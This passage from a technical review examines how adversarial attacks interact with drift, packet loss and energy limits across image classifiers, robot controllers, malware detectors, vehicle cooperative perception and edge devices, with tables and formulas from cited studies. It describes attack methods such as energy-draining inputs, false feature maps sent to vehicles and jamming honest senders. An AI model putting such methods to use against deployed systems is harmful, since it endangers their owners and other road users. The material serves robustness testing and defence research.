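Multiplying the effects of the separate faults predicts both results to within a percentage point, while adding them predicts far too much damage. Each figure comes from 2,400 runs, so sampling error is probably one or two percentage points. The totals show no sign of a harmful interaction between these faults. The published results do not compare the same cases across conditions, so individual cases could still have switched between success and failure, as they did in LIBERO-CTRL.

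Lee and colleagues switched the other faults off completely in the single-fault runs but left them at the level of a normal arm in the combined runs. This small flaw in the comparison adds a little stress to the combined runs, so the true effect of the listed faults may be slightly milder than the table shows.

The flaw matters more in comparisons between joints. With all three faults, π0 scored 34.5% when only the three joints near the base were worn and 43.9% when only the elbow was. Multiplication predicts 16.6% for the two together, but the measured rate with all seven joints worn was 23.0%. The prediction counts the damage from normal faults twice, because the other joints had normal faults in both partial tests. This would explain the whole gap if normal faults alone reduced success to about 66%, but Lee and colleagues give no score for that condition.

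How long faults last can matter more than how many act at once. π0 scored 21.1% when errors in weight compensation were present throughout the run. It scored 42.3% in the heavy-payload scenario, which combined the same errors with compliance, but only while the gripper held something.

Training a controller against small, deliberately harmful changes to its commands did not reliably protect it against worn joints. Lee and colleagues tested this using the training method of Guo and colleagues. With friction, backlash and compliance combined, the training raised the success rate of π0.5 from 29.5% to 33.8% but lowered that of π0 from 23.0% to 20.0%. No run combined the harmful changes with worn joints.

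Lee and colleagues also used two physical arms of the same model, one new and one a year old. Without adaptation, the controllers averaged 38% to 43% success on both. The difference between commanded and actual movement was 32.9% of the command on the new arm and 35.0% on the old one, so a year of use had changed it little. Friction, backlash and compliance act together in these arms, and researchers cannot switch off one of these effects to measure how much it contributes. Lee and colleagues moved the controlled tests to a simulator because a large set of arms in different states of wear would be impractical to assemble, and extreme settings could damage the hardware.

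## Experiments that combine attacks with drift or packet loss

The robot experiments did not include an attacker. The best evidence on drift combined with a real search for the worst case comes from image classifiers. Researchers have attacked the same networks on ordinary and shifted images and published all four scores needed to calculate an interaction. There is much less evidence on attacks combined with packet loss. The vehicle experiments described below measure parts of the problem, but none of their comparisons crosses attacks with packet loss.

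### Attacking a network on unfamiliar data

The usual design starts with adversarial training, in which an attack alters the images within a fixed limit at every training step and the network learns to classify them correctly. The researchers then test the network, with and without an attack, on ordinary images and on shifted ones, such as blurred photographs or photographs from another source. They recompute the attack for each shifted image.

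Two older findings from this field seem to conflict. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, found that a harmless-looking change to the images can sharply change how much robustness adversarial training achieves. A mathematical example shows why. Suppose an image consists of *d* colour values between 0 and 1, all combinations are equally likely, and the class depends only on whether the first value exceeds one half. An attacker who may change each value by ε succeeds only when the first value is within ε of one half. Even a classifier that makes no errors on clean images therefore fails on a share 2ε of them. Now rearrange the images so that the class depends on whether the average of all the values exceeds one half. A classifier can still be perfect on clean images, but the attacker can push every value in the same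 direction, and the share of failures is at least

$$1-\frac{1}{4d\varepsilon^2}.$$

A small colour image has 3,072 values. At the common limit of 8/255, the attack succeeds on about 6% of images in the original arrangement and at least 92% in the new one.

Real images gave similar results. Ding and colleagues rounded every pixel in a set of handwritten digits to black or white, a change people barely notice. Their training method could guarantee an error rate under attack of at most 3.00% on the rounded digits, compared with at most 37.70% on the originals. Changing the brightness curve of colour photographs also changed the robustness of networks trained on them.

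In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* (2022), Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues trained networks on images from several sources and attacked them on images from an unseen source. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, accuracy under attack was 76.0% on the training sources and 56.7% on the unseen one. Networks that were more robust on the training sources also tended to be more robust on the unseen one.

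Both findings can hold because the experiments measured different things. Ding and colleagues trained a new network on each version of the images and measured how much robustness was achievable on that version. Alhamoud and colleagues tested one network on new images without retraining it and measured how much of its robustness remained. A network can keep three-quarters of its robustness on new images even if retraining on those images would produce far more or far less.

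The 2022 design resembles a camera's situation between the first snow and the next software update. The 2019 result applies to the update itself, because retraining on recent pictures may restore ordinary accuracy without restoring robustness. The camera's owner should therefore repeat the attack test after the update.

### Four-cell results for attack and drift

*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) later expanded testing to 706 networks and 23 shifts, made up of 15 artificial corruptions and eight alternative image collections. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) reports scores for a vision transformer, a newer type of network, on images with the strongest grade of corruption.

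Besides added losses and multiplied success rates, the table below includes predictions from a shared safety margin, on the assumption that the images' margins follow a bell curve and each stressor uses up a fixed amount of every margin. The combined success rate $S_{ad}$ then follows from the clean rate $S_0$, the attacked rate $S_a$ and the shifted rate $S_d$:

$$\Phi^{-1}(S_{ad})=\Phi^{-1}(S_a)+\Phi^{-1}(S_d)-\Phi^{-1}(S_0).$$

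The first four rows of the table use results from Alhamoud and colleagues, the next two from *OODRobustBench*, and the last two from Wang and colleagues. All figures are percentages of images classified correctly, and the last three columns are predictions for the combined case.

| Data | Clean | Shifted | Attacked | Both | Added losses | Multiplied rates | Shared margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
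| PACS | 92.8 | 75.3 | 76.0 | 56.7 | 58.5 | 61.6 | 47.1 |
| OfficeHome | 72.0 | 52.2 | 52.3 | 34.0 | 32.5 | 37.9 | 31.9 |
| VLCS | 79.7 | 69.2 | 58.8 | 47.1 | 48.2 | 51.0 | 45.6 |
| TerraIncognita | 71.6 | 27.5 | 52.9 | 4.0 | 8.8 | 20.3 | 13.6 |
| CIFAR-10, strong defence | 93.2 | 76.0 | 70.7 | 44.4 | 53.5 | 57.7 | 40.5 |
| CIFAR-10, weak defence | 83.3 | 64.9 | 43.3 | 25.3 | 24.9 | 33.7 | 22.6 |
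| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 85.0 | 69.6 | 43.6 | 25.2 | 28.1 | 35.7 | 24.6 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 64.1 | 43.8 | 24.4 | 11.4 | 4.1 | 16.7 | 11.3 |

Multiplication overestimates the combined accuracy in every row, by 4 to 16 points. It assumes that an attack defeats the same share of otherwise correct images before and after the shift, but in these tests the share was larger after the shift. When the losses are added instead, five combined results are worse than predicted and three are better. On CIFAR-100, the combined result is 7 points better than addition predicts and 5 points worse than multiplication predicts.

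The shared-margin prediction comes within 4 points in six of the eight rows. In the other two, it is too pessimistic for PACS and too optimistic for TerraIncognita, by almost 10 points each. The overall fit is consistent with the idea that drift moves images closer to an error, so a smaller attack is enough to cause one. It does not prove that idea, because the prediction assumes a bell curve and eight rows from three studies are a small sample.

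TerraIncognita is the most relevant dataset for the example camera because it consists of wildlife pictures from cameras at different sites. The attack made the network misclassify about a quarter of the pictures it otherwise classified correctly at familiar sites, and 86% of such pictures at an unfamiliar site. However, even without an attack, the network classified only 27.5% of pictures at the unfamiliar site correctly, so a test of drift alone would have ruled it out.

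### Predicting the combined score from other networks

*OODRobustBench* concludes that networks with stronger defences lose more robustness when the data shift. In the table, the strong defence drops from 70.7% to 44.4% and the weak one from 43.3% to 25.3%. But as a proportion of the multiplicative prediction, the shortfall hardly depends on the strength of the defence. For the 20 networks in the benchmark's main comparison, combined accuracy is between 73% and 82% of that prediction. For similar networks and shifts, multiplying the rates and subtracting about a quarter of the product would be a reasonable first estimate.

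Results for other networks can give a better estimate. Under most of the shifts, a straight line fitted across many networks that predicts robustness on shifted data from robustness on ordinary data explains over 90% of the variation. A tester with a new network could measure its score under attack on ordinary images and use the line to estimate its score under attack on shifted ones. This works only if someone has already run the combined test on many similar networks, and the fit is poorer under noise, fog and changed contrast. One defence, HAT, lost 46 points of robust accuracy under random noise, compared with 9 for the average network, and fell from 22nd to 57th place once the benchmark included shifts.

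Separate scores can even put two networks in the wrong order. Wang and colleagues compared ordinary adversarial training, which adjusts every weight in the network, with LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead:

| CIFAR-10, corrupted | Clean | Shifted | Attacked | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights trained | 85.0 | 69.6 | 43.6 | 25.2 |
| LoRA | 79.5 | 65.5 | 41.6 | 26.8 |

The LoRA network did worse in each of the three separate conditions but better in the combined one. The gap is small, and another training run might flip it, but the ranking also reversed in the same way on two other shifted collections. The shared-margin formula predicts the reversal in two of the three cases, while the additive and multiplicative models predict it in none.

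A defence against one stressor may give no protection against the other. CARD-Deck, a leading method for corrupted images, classified 83.5% of shifted images correctly in *OODRobustBench*, but only 1.0% of ordinary images under attack and 0.5% with both stressors. Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy under drift. On PACS it lowered accuracy on the unfamiliar source from 80.2% to 75.3% without an attack. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) shows theoretically that adversarial training can raise or lower this accuracy, depending on how clearly the features separate the classes and how strongly the training data link a class to something irrelevant, such as a background.

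Many evaluations still test each stress only separately. *Explainability-Guided Defense* (2026), for example, tests two attacks and a set of corrupted images as three separate scenarios, but does not test an attack on a corrupted image.

### Malware detectors and models that adapt

Malware detectors face drift that researchers don't have to simulate, because malware writers keep changing their programs. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) tested a detector that adapts to new Windows malware using a few labelled samples from each new month. An attacker who had full knowledge of the detector and could alter its input features directly evaded it every time. A more realistic attacker, who could see the detector's scores and rewrote the program file without breaking it, succeeded 13% of the time.

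The best defences cut these rates to 3.2% and 5.1%, but training against one attack gave no protection against the other. Defending against the feature attack required attacked samples from both the old and the new malware. For rewritten files, attacked samples from the new malware were enough, and adding old ones reduced ordinary detection by 32–44% for a small gain. All these rates were measured after drift and adaptation, so they do not show whether drift made the attacks easier.

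*REPLICANT* (2026) suggests that drift makes attacks more successful. The study attacks Android malware detectors with programs from the year after training, and uses no later programs because more drift would inflate the attack's success rate. It also counts only malware that every detector catches without an attack. This isolates the effect of the attack but leaves out the malware that drift alone lets through. If drift let 60% of malware through and the attack got 90% of the remainder past the detector, the detector would catch only 4% of all malware, while the attack's reported success rate would be 90%.

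Some image classifiers keep adapting to the pictures they receive, and an attacker who supplies some of those pictures can exploit this. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) reports that such attacks generally succeed more often under stronger corruptions, such as glass blur and noise, and least often under changed brightness. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, found that attacks designed for malware classifiers work differently against the separate drift detectors that accompany them. A tester therefore has to attack the classifier and the detector together to learn whether the detector raises an alarm when the classifier fails.

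### Attacks that mix colour, rotation and pixel changes

An attacker can also combine several changes that would each pass for ordinary drift. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (2022) describes an attack that rotates an image and changes its hue, saturation, brightness and contrast, using a search to set the strength of each change. This is a composition as defined earlier, since the changes act on the same image.

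The order of the changes can matter because each one acts on the result of the one before. For example, adding 50 to a colour value of 220, on a scale from 0 to 255, takes it to the maximum of 255, and multiplying by 0.8 then gives 204. In the reverse order, 220 becomes 176 and then 226. If an attacker adds pixel noise of up to 8 steps and then raises the contrast by 20%, the noise grows to almost 10 steps. A benchmark therefore has to specify whether its limits apply to each change or to the final image. The six kinds of change, including pixel noise, can be applied in 720 different orders.

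*CARBEN* (2022), a benchmark for attacks that apply several changes to an image in sequence, includes code that searches for the most harmful order. Its demonstration always starts with pixel noise and ends with rotation. Testing both orders on the same images would show how much the order matters.

*CARBEN* also ranks the ten leading models on RobustBench under a standard pixel attack and under the full composite attack, and finds a low correlation between the two rankings. This is evidence that the extra kinds of change matter, but the comparison doesn't test the effect of their order. The ten models also have similar scores, so small differences can change the ranking.

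Training against composite attacks does not prevent drift from reducing accuracy. In *OODRobustBench*, a network trained this way scored 82.1% on clean images, 65.7% on shifted ones, 41.9% under attack and 24.8% with both stressors, close to the 25.5% predicted by adding the two separate losses. The attack changed only pixels, so the test does not show how the network would perform under composite attacks combined with drift.

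### Two opposite effects of packet loss

When several devices send information to one receiver and one of them sends false data, packet loss can help the attack by removing genuine messages that would have outvoted the false one, or hinder it by removing the false message. Which effect is larger depends partly on how the receiver combines the messages that arrive.

If the receiver takes a plain average, the effects cancel. Suppose there are $n$ senders and the link drops each message independently with probability $q$. The false message arrives less often but counts for more when it does. Every sender is in the same position, so the expected weight of the false message is

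$$\frac{1-q^n}{n},$$

which is almost exactly $1/n$ at moderate loss rates.

A vote behaves differently. Suppose three honest cars and one attacker report to another car, and the false report prevails only if it arrives and at most one honest report does. The probability of that is

$$(1-q)(3q^2-2q^3).$$

Without packet loss the attack always fails. It succeeds 2.5% of the time at 10% loss and 15% at 30% loss. Success peaks at 26% at about 58% loss, then falls to 10% at 90% loss because the false report rarely arrives. A test at one loss rate could therefore miss the worst case. An attacker who can jam the honest cars while keeping a good connection benefits from their lost packets while its own false report still gets through.

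### Cooperative perception between vehicles

In cooperative perception, connected vehicles and roadside units exchange maps of features that their neural networks extract from sensor data. Each receiver fuses these maps with its own before detecting objects. This lets a car detect objects hidden from its own sensors, but one false map can corrupt the results. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks*, measured the damage by average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1. In simulated traffic, their attack cut the score of one system, STAMP, from 0.899 to 0.063. On real recordings from a vehicle and a roadside unit, it cut the score of another system, HEAL, from 0.744 to 0.290.

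In the same study, replacing the attacker's map with zeros when no attack was under way changed the scores on the real recordings by at most 0.011. So if the receiver ignores a missing map, losing the false one should nearly undo the attack in that frame. With 30% of the false maps lost, a rough weighted average gives HEAL a score of about 0.43. The true figure could differ, because average precision over all frames is not the mean of the scores for each frame. A receiver that reuses the last map when one is missing could do worse, because a false map would stay in use while later messages are lost.

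Wang and colleagues combined their attack with delay, but they delayed the messages the attacker received, not those the victim received. When the attacker used the victim's previous broadcast instead of the current one, the victim's score rose by at most 0.008. Storing the features with 8 bits made almost no difference. Using 4 bits weakened the attack by 0.084 on one system and hardly changed it on two others. The comparison gives only the scores under attack, so an interaction can't be calculated from it. Another of the systems, V2VAM, comes from work on lossy links, but the attack reduced its score from 0.957 to 0.043, so a design that copes with missing messages may offer little protection against false ones.

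Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, provide evidence on the opposing effect, that honest messages weaken an attack. Their attacker tries to make a car appear to the victim 0.5 to 2 metres from its true position. Messages from honest vehicles that see the car pull the detection back towards that position, but the attacker can outweigh them by amplifying the false features. In one system, doubling the features raised the success rate from 42% to 59%, and correcting them with a small neural network raised it to 75%. Increasing the number of honest vehicles from one to three made the attack only slightly less accurate. Packet loss would therefore probably weaken this attack overall, because losing honest messages would help the attacker a little, while losing the false message would stop the attack for that frame.

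In the same experiments, a second attacker made the shift more accurate and a third added little. Packet loss would also be less likely to block several attackers working together. If each message has an independent 30% chance of being lost, a lone attacker's message arrives 70% of the time, but at least one message from three attackers arrives 97% of the time.

Defences that look for agreement depend more heavily on the honest messages. Li, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Among Us*, propose one called ROBOSAC. The car picks $s$ neighbours at random and compares its detections with and without their maps. If the two roughly agree, it accepts the maps, and otherwise it draws another group. If a share $\eta$ of the neighbours are attackers, the number of draws needed to find an honest group with probability $p$ is

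$$N=\left\lceil\frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln\left[1-(1-\eta)^s\right]}\right\rceil.$$

With one attacker among five neighbours, the car needs five draws to be 99% sure of finding two honest partners. If the link loses two of the honest messages, the attacker is one of three and the car needs eight draws. The formula slightly underestimates the number of draws for such small groups, and counting the possible pairs gives six and twelve instead. If the link loses the false message, the first draw succeeds.

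Under ROBOSAC, a car that runs out of draws falls back on its own sensors, so losing honest messages is likely to leave it with a blind corner rather than make it detect a false object. But checking for agreement works poorly against subtle attacks. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, ROBOSAC detected at most 5% of the small shifts.

### Split inference and federated learning

In split inference, a small device runs the first layers of a neural network and sends the resulting features to a server, which runs the rest. There is only one sender, so no honest message can outvote a false one. If an attacker alters the picture, packet loss removes some of the attack and some of the evidence for the correct answer, and either effect could be larger. An attacker who knows the loss rate but not which packets will drop would look for a perturbation that works on average. With $h$ for the layers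 on the device, $g$ for those on the server and $m$ for a random pattern of lost features, the score under both stressors is the average over test pictures of

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_m\,\mathbf{1}\left[g\bigl(m\odot h(x+\delta)\bigr)=y\right].$$

An attack prepared on a perfect link would miss this adaptation and could make packet loss look like a defence.

In federated learning, many devices train copies of a model on their own data and send only the changes to a server, which combines them and starts another round. If the server takes the mean, the two effects of packet loss cancel on average, as calculated above. To guard against attackers, the server can take the median instead. Each combined value then stays within the range sent by honest devices, as long as most of the updates that arrive come from those devices.

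Packet loss can remove that majority. Suppose six honest devices and four attackers send updates each round. If all ten lose 30% of their messages, the attackers outnumber the honest devices in about 9% of rounds. If only the honest devices lose messages, this happens in 26% of rounds. These percentages come from simple arithmetic, but only an experiment can measure how much damage such rounds do, because the damage depends on the training.

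### A four-cell test of attack and packet loss

For cooperative perception, a tester could replay the same traffic recordings under four conditions: no stressors, 30% packet loss, one false sender, and both stressors together. Both conditions with packet loss should use the same pattern of lost messages, and the attacker should know the loss rate but not the pattern. The score could be the share of nearby road users that the car detects, and the earlier formula gives the two-way interaction from the four scores.

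An interaction near zero could still result from two large effects that cancel out. To separate them, the tester should add two runs with the attack, one in which only honest messages drop and one in which only false messages do. The tester should also vary the loss rate, the length of the bursts and the number of honest neighbours. A false message that overrides the message from one honest neighbour may not override messages from three. The tester also has to specify whether the receiver ignores a missing map or reuses the last one.

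The same design works for split inference, with lost blocks of features in place of lost maps. For federated learning, each condition needs several complete training runs, because a false update that gets through in one round affects all later rounds.

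## Experiments that combine attacks with energy and compute limits

An energy limit can stop a device from producing information at all, whereas packet loss removes information that the device has already spent energy to produce. Energy limits can interact with an attack in three ways. Attackers can craft inputs that take more energy to process, defences use energy that the device needs for its task, and methods that reduce the energy or compute a network needs also change the network that the attacker targets. Most of the experiments below measure only one of these effects. The only one that ran a battery down changed the inputs at random and had no attacker.

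### Inputs that take more energy to process

A conventional image classifier does nearly the same arithmetic on every picture, so an attacker can change its answer but hardly its energy use. Many energy-saving designs do less work on easy inputs. Some chips skip multiplications by zero, and early-exit networks stop once an intermediate layer's prediction passes a confidence threshold. An attacker can search for inputs that remove these savings, often without changing the answer. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) traces these attacks to a 2021 paper and notes that they push a system back to its unoptimised state. An attack can therefore add no more energy use than the optimisation saved. If skipping zeros halves a chip's energy use, an attack on the skipping can at most double it.

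The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2021 attacks raised energy use and response time about thirtyfold on language models, mostly by making them process or produce more text. The effect on image classifiers was smaller, and a later study could not reproduce the original results, finding an increase of at most about 3%.

The effect on a whole device also depends on how much of its energy goes to the part under attack. If that part accounts for a share $s$ of the total and its energy use rises by a factor $a$, the total rises by a factor of

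$$1+s(a-1).$$

For the example camera, inference accounts for 8.8 of the 28.7 mJ per cycle, so $s$ is 0.31. A 3% rise in inference energy would raise the total energy per cycle by less than 1%, and a doubling would raise it by 31%. If the software allows back-to-back cycles, someone who kept triggering the motion sensor would make the camera use about 229 joules an hour and drain its battery in 29 hours instead of 90 days.

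Spiking networks are more exposed than ordinary image classifiers to attacks that raise energy use, because their neurons exchange brief pulses and, on suitable chips, use energy mainly when a pulse arrives. In *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2026) attacked three such networks, which recognised handwritten digits, spoken digits and gestures. They counted synaptic operations, one for each pulse that reaches a connection. Perturbations tailored to each recording multiplied the count by 1.5 to 2.6 and left at least 98% of predictions unchanged. But finding one for a 1.5-second gesture took about four minutes on a data-centre processor, far too long for a live attack.

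Raptis and Stratigopoulos therefore also computed one fixed pattern per network, which an attacker could prepare in about a minute and apply to every input. The pattern raised the count by only 9% to 24% and changed 9% to 27% of the predictions, so the owner would be more likely to notice it.

### Measured and estimated joules

Raptis and Stratigopoulos estimated energy by multiplying the operation count by 23.6 picojoules, a published figure for Intel's Loihi 1 chip, rather than measuring it on a chip. For gestures, this gives 8.98 mJ per recording without an attack, 22.22 mJ with a tailored perturbation and 9.79 mJ with the fixed pattern. The estimate leaves out the power the chip draws regardless of activity and the energy it uses to update its neurons. If these made up half of the real consumption without an attack and stayed constant, 2.6 times as many operations would multiply the total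 by only 1.8.

*DeepPerform* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) shows how far operation counts and energy use can diverge. The researchers attacked five image classifiers that skip layers or stop early, and measured energy with the power monitor of a Jetson TX2, a small computer for robots and other devices. The perturbations were about as large as the usual 8/255. On one network, they raised the number of operations by 228% on average. Energy use rose by 260% on the board's general-purpose processor (CPU) but by only 88% on its graphics processor (GPU). Across the five networks, the correlation between operations and energy on ordinary inputs ranged from 0.53 to 0.99.

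Chen and colleagues also ran the networks on a phone with just enough charge for 10,000 ordinary pictures. With randomly altered pictures, the same charge lasted for only 3,576 to 6,332, depending on the network. No attacker chose these changes, so sensor noise or a dirty lens might have a similar effect. On a device with this kind of network, drift could shorten battery life as well as lower accuracy.

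The size of the effect is hard to explain by operation counts alone. The network that processed 3,576 pictures uses 110 million operations on an average picture and 252 million when it runs in full. That is 2.3 times as many operations, but the battery result implies 2.8 times the energy per picture. Perhaps the phone was hotter or busier during one of the runs. Repeating both in alternating order would show whether the difference persists.

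### Attacks on devices with little time or capacity to spare

A compute limit is often a deadline. *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) attacks systems that detect objects in each video frame and then match them to objects from earlier frames. The detectors take the same time on every frame, but matching takes longer when there are more detections, so the attack creates false ones. On a Jetson AGX Orin board, one fixed perturbation per detector, limited to 8/255, lengthened total processing by 9% to 47% with ByteTrack, a common matching program. No frame missed its 33-millisecond deadline. At 32/255, a much more visible change, processing with another matching program took up to 13.5 times as long and missed every deadline.

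The attack at 8/255 was harmless because the board had time to spare before each frame's deadline. A lower clock speed saves power but uses up that time. Suppose a frame normally takes 15 milliseconds. An attack that adds 47% raises this to 22 milliseconds, and halving the clock speed raises it to 30. Together the slowdowns multiply and raise it to 44, and only this combination misses the deadline. Gu and colleagues kept the clock speed fixed, so they did not test this case.

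Spare capacity matters in the same way when devices share a server. In *GateDrain* (2026), Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues studied a small network on a device that answers when it is confident and otherwise sends the picture to a larger network in the cloud. Perturbations of up to 8/255 raised the share of pictures sent from 46.3% to 99.9%. How much this delays other users depends on how busy the server already is. In the simplest queueing model, the average wait is

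$$W=\frac{\rho}{\mu(1-\rho)},$$

where $\mu$ is the number of requests the server can handle per second and $\rho$ is the share of that capacity in use. With the study's figure of about 36.5 requests per second, the model gives these waits:

| Pictures per second, all devices | No attack | 40% of pictures attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 13 ms | 24 ms |
| 50 | 47 ms | 343 ms |

Adding the separate increases gives a predicted wait of 58 milliseconds for the combination, a sixth of the actual wait. The formula assumes an unlimited queue. Gu and colleagues used measured processing times and a limited queue, and found that the 99th-percentile delay for ordinary users rose about tenfold near full capacity. They stress that this factor is specific to their main setting.

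### What defences cost

Some defences use no extra energy once deployed. Adversarial training, for instance, changes a network's weights but not the number of operations it performs. Other defences repeat the computation. If the example camera used randomised smoothing with ten noisy copies of each picture, a cycle would take 108 mJ instead of 28.7 mJ, and the battery would last about 32 days instead of 90, even though ten copies certify practically nothing, as calculated earlier. With 100 copies, the battery would last about four days.

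In *Benchmarking the Energy Cost of Assurance in Neuromorphic Edge Robotics*, Kaczmarek (2026) measured both robustness and energy on the Akida AKD1000, a commercial chip for spiking networks. The network looked for anomalies in simulated sensor data of a lunar rover's surroundings, and an attack succeeded if the network classified an anomaly as normal. One attack searched for harmful changes to the input. The other shifted pulses by random amounts of up to 3 milliseconds, so it is closer to noise than to a worst-case attack.

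Kaczmarek added three defences one after another. The first uses an input encoding that tolerates small timing shifts. The second raises a neuron's firing threshold after each pulse, and the third slows learning at connections whose weights fluctuate.

| Defences | Success of searched attack (%) | Success of random shifts (%) | Energy per inference (µJ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1 | 75.8 | 48.2 |
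| Input encoding | 45.9 | 35.0 | 51.4 |
| Encoding and thresholds | 32.1 | 30.2 | 49.8 |
| All three | 18.7 | 25.1 | 45.1 |

The system used 6.4% less energy with the full defence than with no defence, because the defence reduced the number of pulses by about 6%. Accuracy on ordinary data hardly changed. Kaczmarek expects no comparable saving on conventional processors, which would still carry out the full calculation.

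The energy figures come from the board's own power sensors, so they are stronger evidence than operation counts, but no run had an energy cap. Part of the input encoding ran on the computer that controlled the board, so the sensors missed energy that a robot would have to supply from its own battery. Each set of defences also has only one energy figure, so the results do not show whether the attacks raised consumption, as the work on spiking networks above suggests they could.

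The searched attack may also have been weak. It took ten steps of 0.01, so it could move an input at most 0.10 from its starting point. When Kaczmarek raised the limit from 0.10 to 0.15 and kept the same steps, success against the full defence still rose from 18.7% to 35.4%. With those settings, the extra success could only have come from a different starting point, such as a random one. A longer search might succeed even more often.

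Defences against attacks that add computation can reduce accuracy instead of using more energy. For the attack that creates false boxes, the survey by Gu and colleagues describes a cap on the number of boxes passed on for matching. The cap almost eliminated the slowdown, but with one detector it let through only 42% of the detections on unattacked frames. Another defence, TrackShield, added about a millisecond per frame and cut missed deadlines under a different attack from 100% to 0.7%. It did not restore tracking accuracy, so the results were still often wrong.

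### Cheaper networks under attack

As described earlier, adversarial patches can carry over from a full-precision network to quantised versions, but attacks that slow detectors down carry over less consistently. Independent researchers re-tested four of these slowdown attacks, and the survey by Gu and colleagues reports that one of them, Overload, also worked on 8-bit networks.

The cloud experiments again show that a prepared attack's failure is weak evidence of robustness. Gu and colleagues tested 12 simple defences there, including reducing the picture's bit depth, and all 12 failed once the attacker took the defence into account. Some networks choose their precision separately for each input, so an attacker can try to force them to use higher precision, which takes more computation.

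Pruning, which removes connections or whole parts of a network, can reduce exposure to energy attacks. The survey describes a study of models whose training data an attacker had manipulated to make them use more energy. Pruning cut their energy use from about 4 times the normal level to 1.3 times, with some loss of accuracy. This is plausible because an attacker's inputs can force a device to do work it would skip on easy inputs, but can't restore work that pruning has permanently removed. In *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested similarly manipulated models on phones and concluded that newer chips with built-in accelerators may be more vulnerable than older ones without them. Neither result shows whether pruned networks are easier or harder to fool.

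A single perturbation can make an early-exit network both less accurate and slower. According to the survey, the DeepSloth attack removed 90% to 100% of the benefit of early exits and cut accuracy by 75% to 99%. Ordinary attacks on the accuracy of an early-exit language model also slowed it down. Testers who attack such networks should therefore record accuracy and energy in the same run. Training a network against these slowdowns made it exit at about the normal point again, but lowered its accuracy by 8 to 18 percentage points.

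### A budget of 1,000 joules

Suppose a device has 1,000 joules and must process 900 frames. Each frame takes 0.3 joules for computation and 0.2 joules for radio transmission. One defence triples the computation. The link may also lose 20% of messages, and the device resends each lost message until it arrives. Each message then takes 1/0.8 = 1.25 attempts on average, which raises the transmission energy to 0.25 joules per frame.

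| Condition | Computation (J) | Radio (J) | Total per frame (J) | Frames | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 2,000 | pass |
| Defence | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 909 | pass |
| 20% packet loss | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 1,818 | pass |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.25 | 1.15 | 869 | fail |

The defence adds 0.60 joules per frame and packet loss adds 0.05. Together they add exactly 0.65, so the two conditions do not interact in energy use. For frame counts, adding the separate losses predicts 727 frames and multiplying the remaining fractions predicts 826, and the combination looks milder than both null models predict. It is still an emergent failure in terms of the mission, because the device can no longer do its job. A tester who reported only the frame counts might miss this and conclude that the two conditions partly offset each other.

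In general, with a budget $B$, computation cost $c$, a defence that multiplies it by $k$, radio cost $r$ and packet loss $q$, the number of frames is

$$N=\frac{B}{kc+\dfrac{r}{1-q}}.$$

The device can process 900 frames at up to 75% packet loss without the defence, but only at up to about 5% with it. Even a small energy attack could therefore keep the defended device from reaching 900 frames. If crafted inputs raised the energy used for computation by 3%, the largest increase found in the later study of image classifiers, the device would process only 887 frames with no packet loss.

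A controller that monitors the battery might respond by switching the defence off. At 20% packet loss, the device can reach 900 frames if it defends the first 841 and leaves the last 59 unprotected. An attacker who waits until then faces an undefended network. If the attacker can also raise packet loss to 40% by jamming the radio, the unprotected frames increase to 184. Neither testing the defence on a full battery nor testing the battery without an attacker would reveal this.

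The controller could instead save energy by sending fewer frames. If it kept the defence on for all 900 frames, computation would use 810 joules, leaving 190 joules, enough to send 760 frames at 20% loss. For a camera that has to report only intruders, not sending 140 empty scenes would be much safer than leaving 59 frames undefended.

### Timing under processor, memory and radio load

Other programs on the same device can also take up computing time. In a trade-press article, *When Correct Outputs Aren't Enough* (2026), Swami reports that an image classifier slowed 9.8-fold between idle and combined load, and that no single stressor revealed the problem. Swami's original paper, *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (2026), contradicts both statements.

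Swami ran the classifier on a Jetson Orin Nano Super, once on the CPU and once on the GPU, with a deadline of 100 milliseconds. The combined load kept the CPU 75% busy, filled half the memory, held four Bluetooth connections open and wrote to disk. The paper calls this load "adversarial", but nobody altered the input pictures. The CPU version gave these times, in milliseconds:

| Load | Average | 99th percentile |
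|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 | 18.6 |
| CPU 25% | 33.4 | 111.4 |
| CPU 50% | 57.8 | 115.8 |
| CPU 75% | 73.7 | 122.1 |
| CPU 100% | 70.9 | 117.0 |
| CPU 75%, memory, Bluetooth and disk | 104.0 | 165.1 |

The CPU's average inference time rose 7.2-fold from idle to combined load. The figure of 9.8 compares the CPU with the GPU, which took about 10.6 milliseconds throughout. A CPU load of only 25% pushed the 99th percentile past the deadline, so a single-stressor test would have revealed the problem. The article understates the failure when it describes one inference in a hundred as too slow. The paper's plot shows the CPU version passing 100 milliseconds at the 75th percentile under combined load, so about a quarter of the results were late.

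The late results were still correct. On the CPU, the outputs were identical under every load, and on the GPU they changed by at most 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both versions would therefore have passed a test of accuracy alone. The GPU's advantage is harder to explain because the GPU version also used different software and lower numerical precision.

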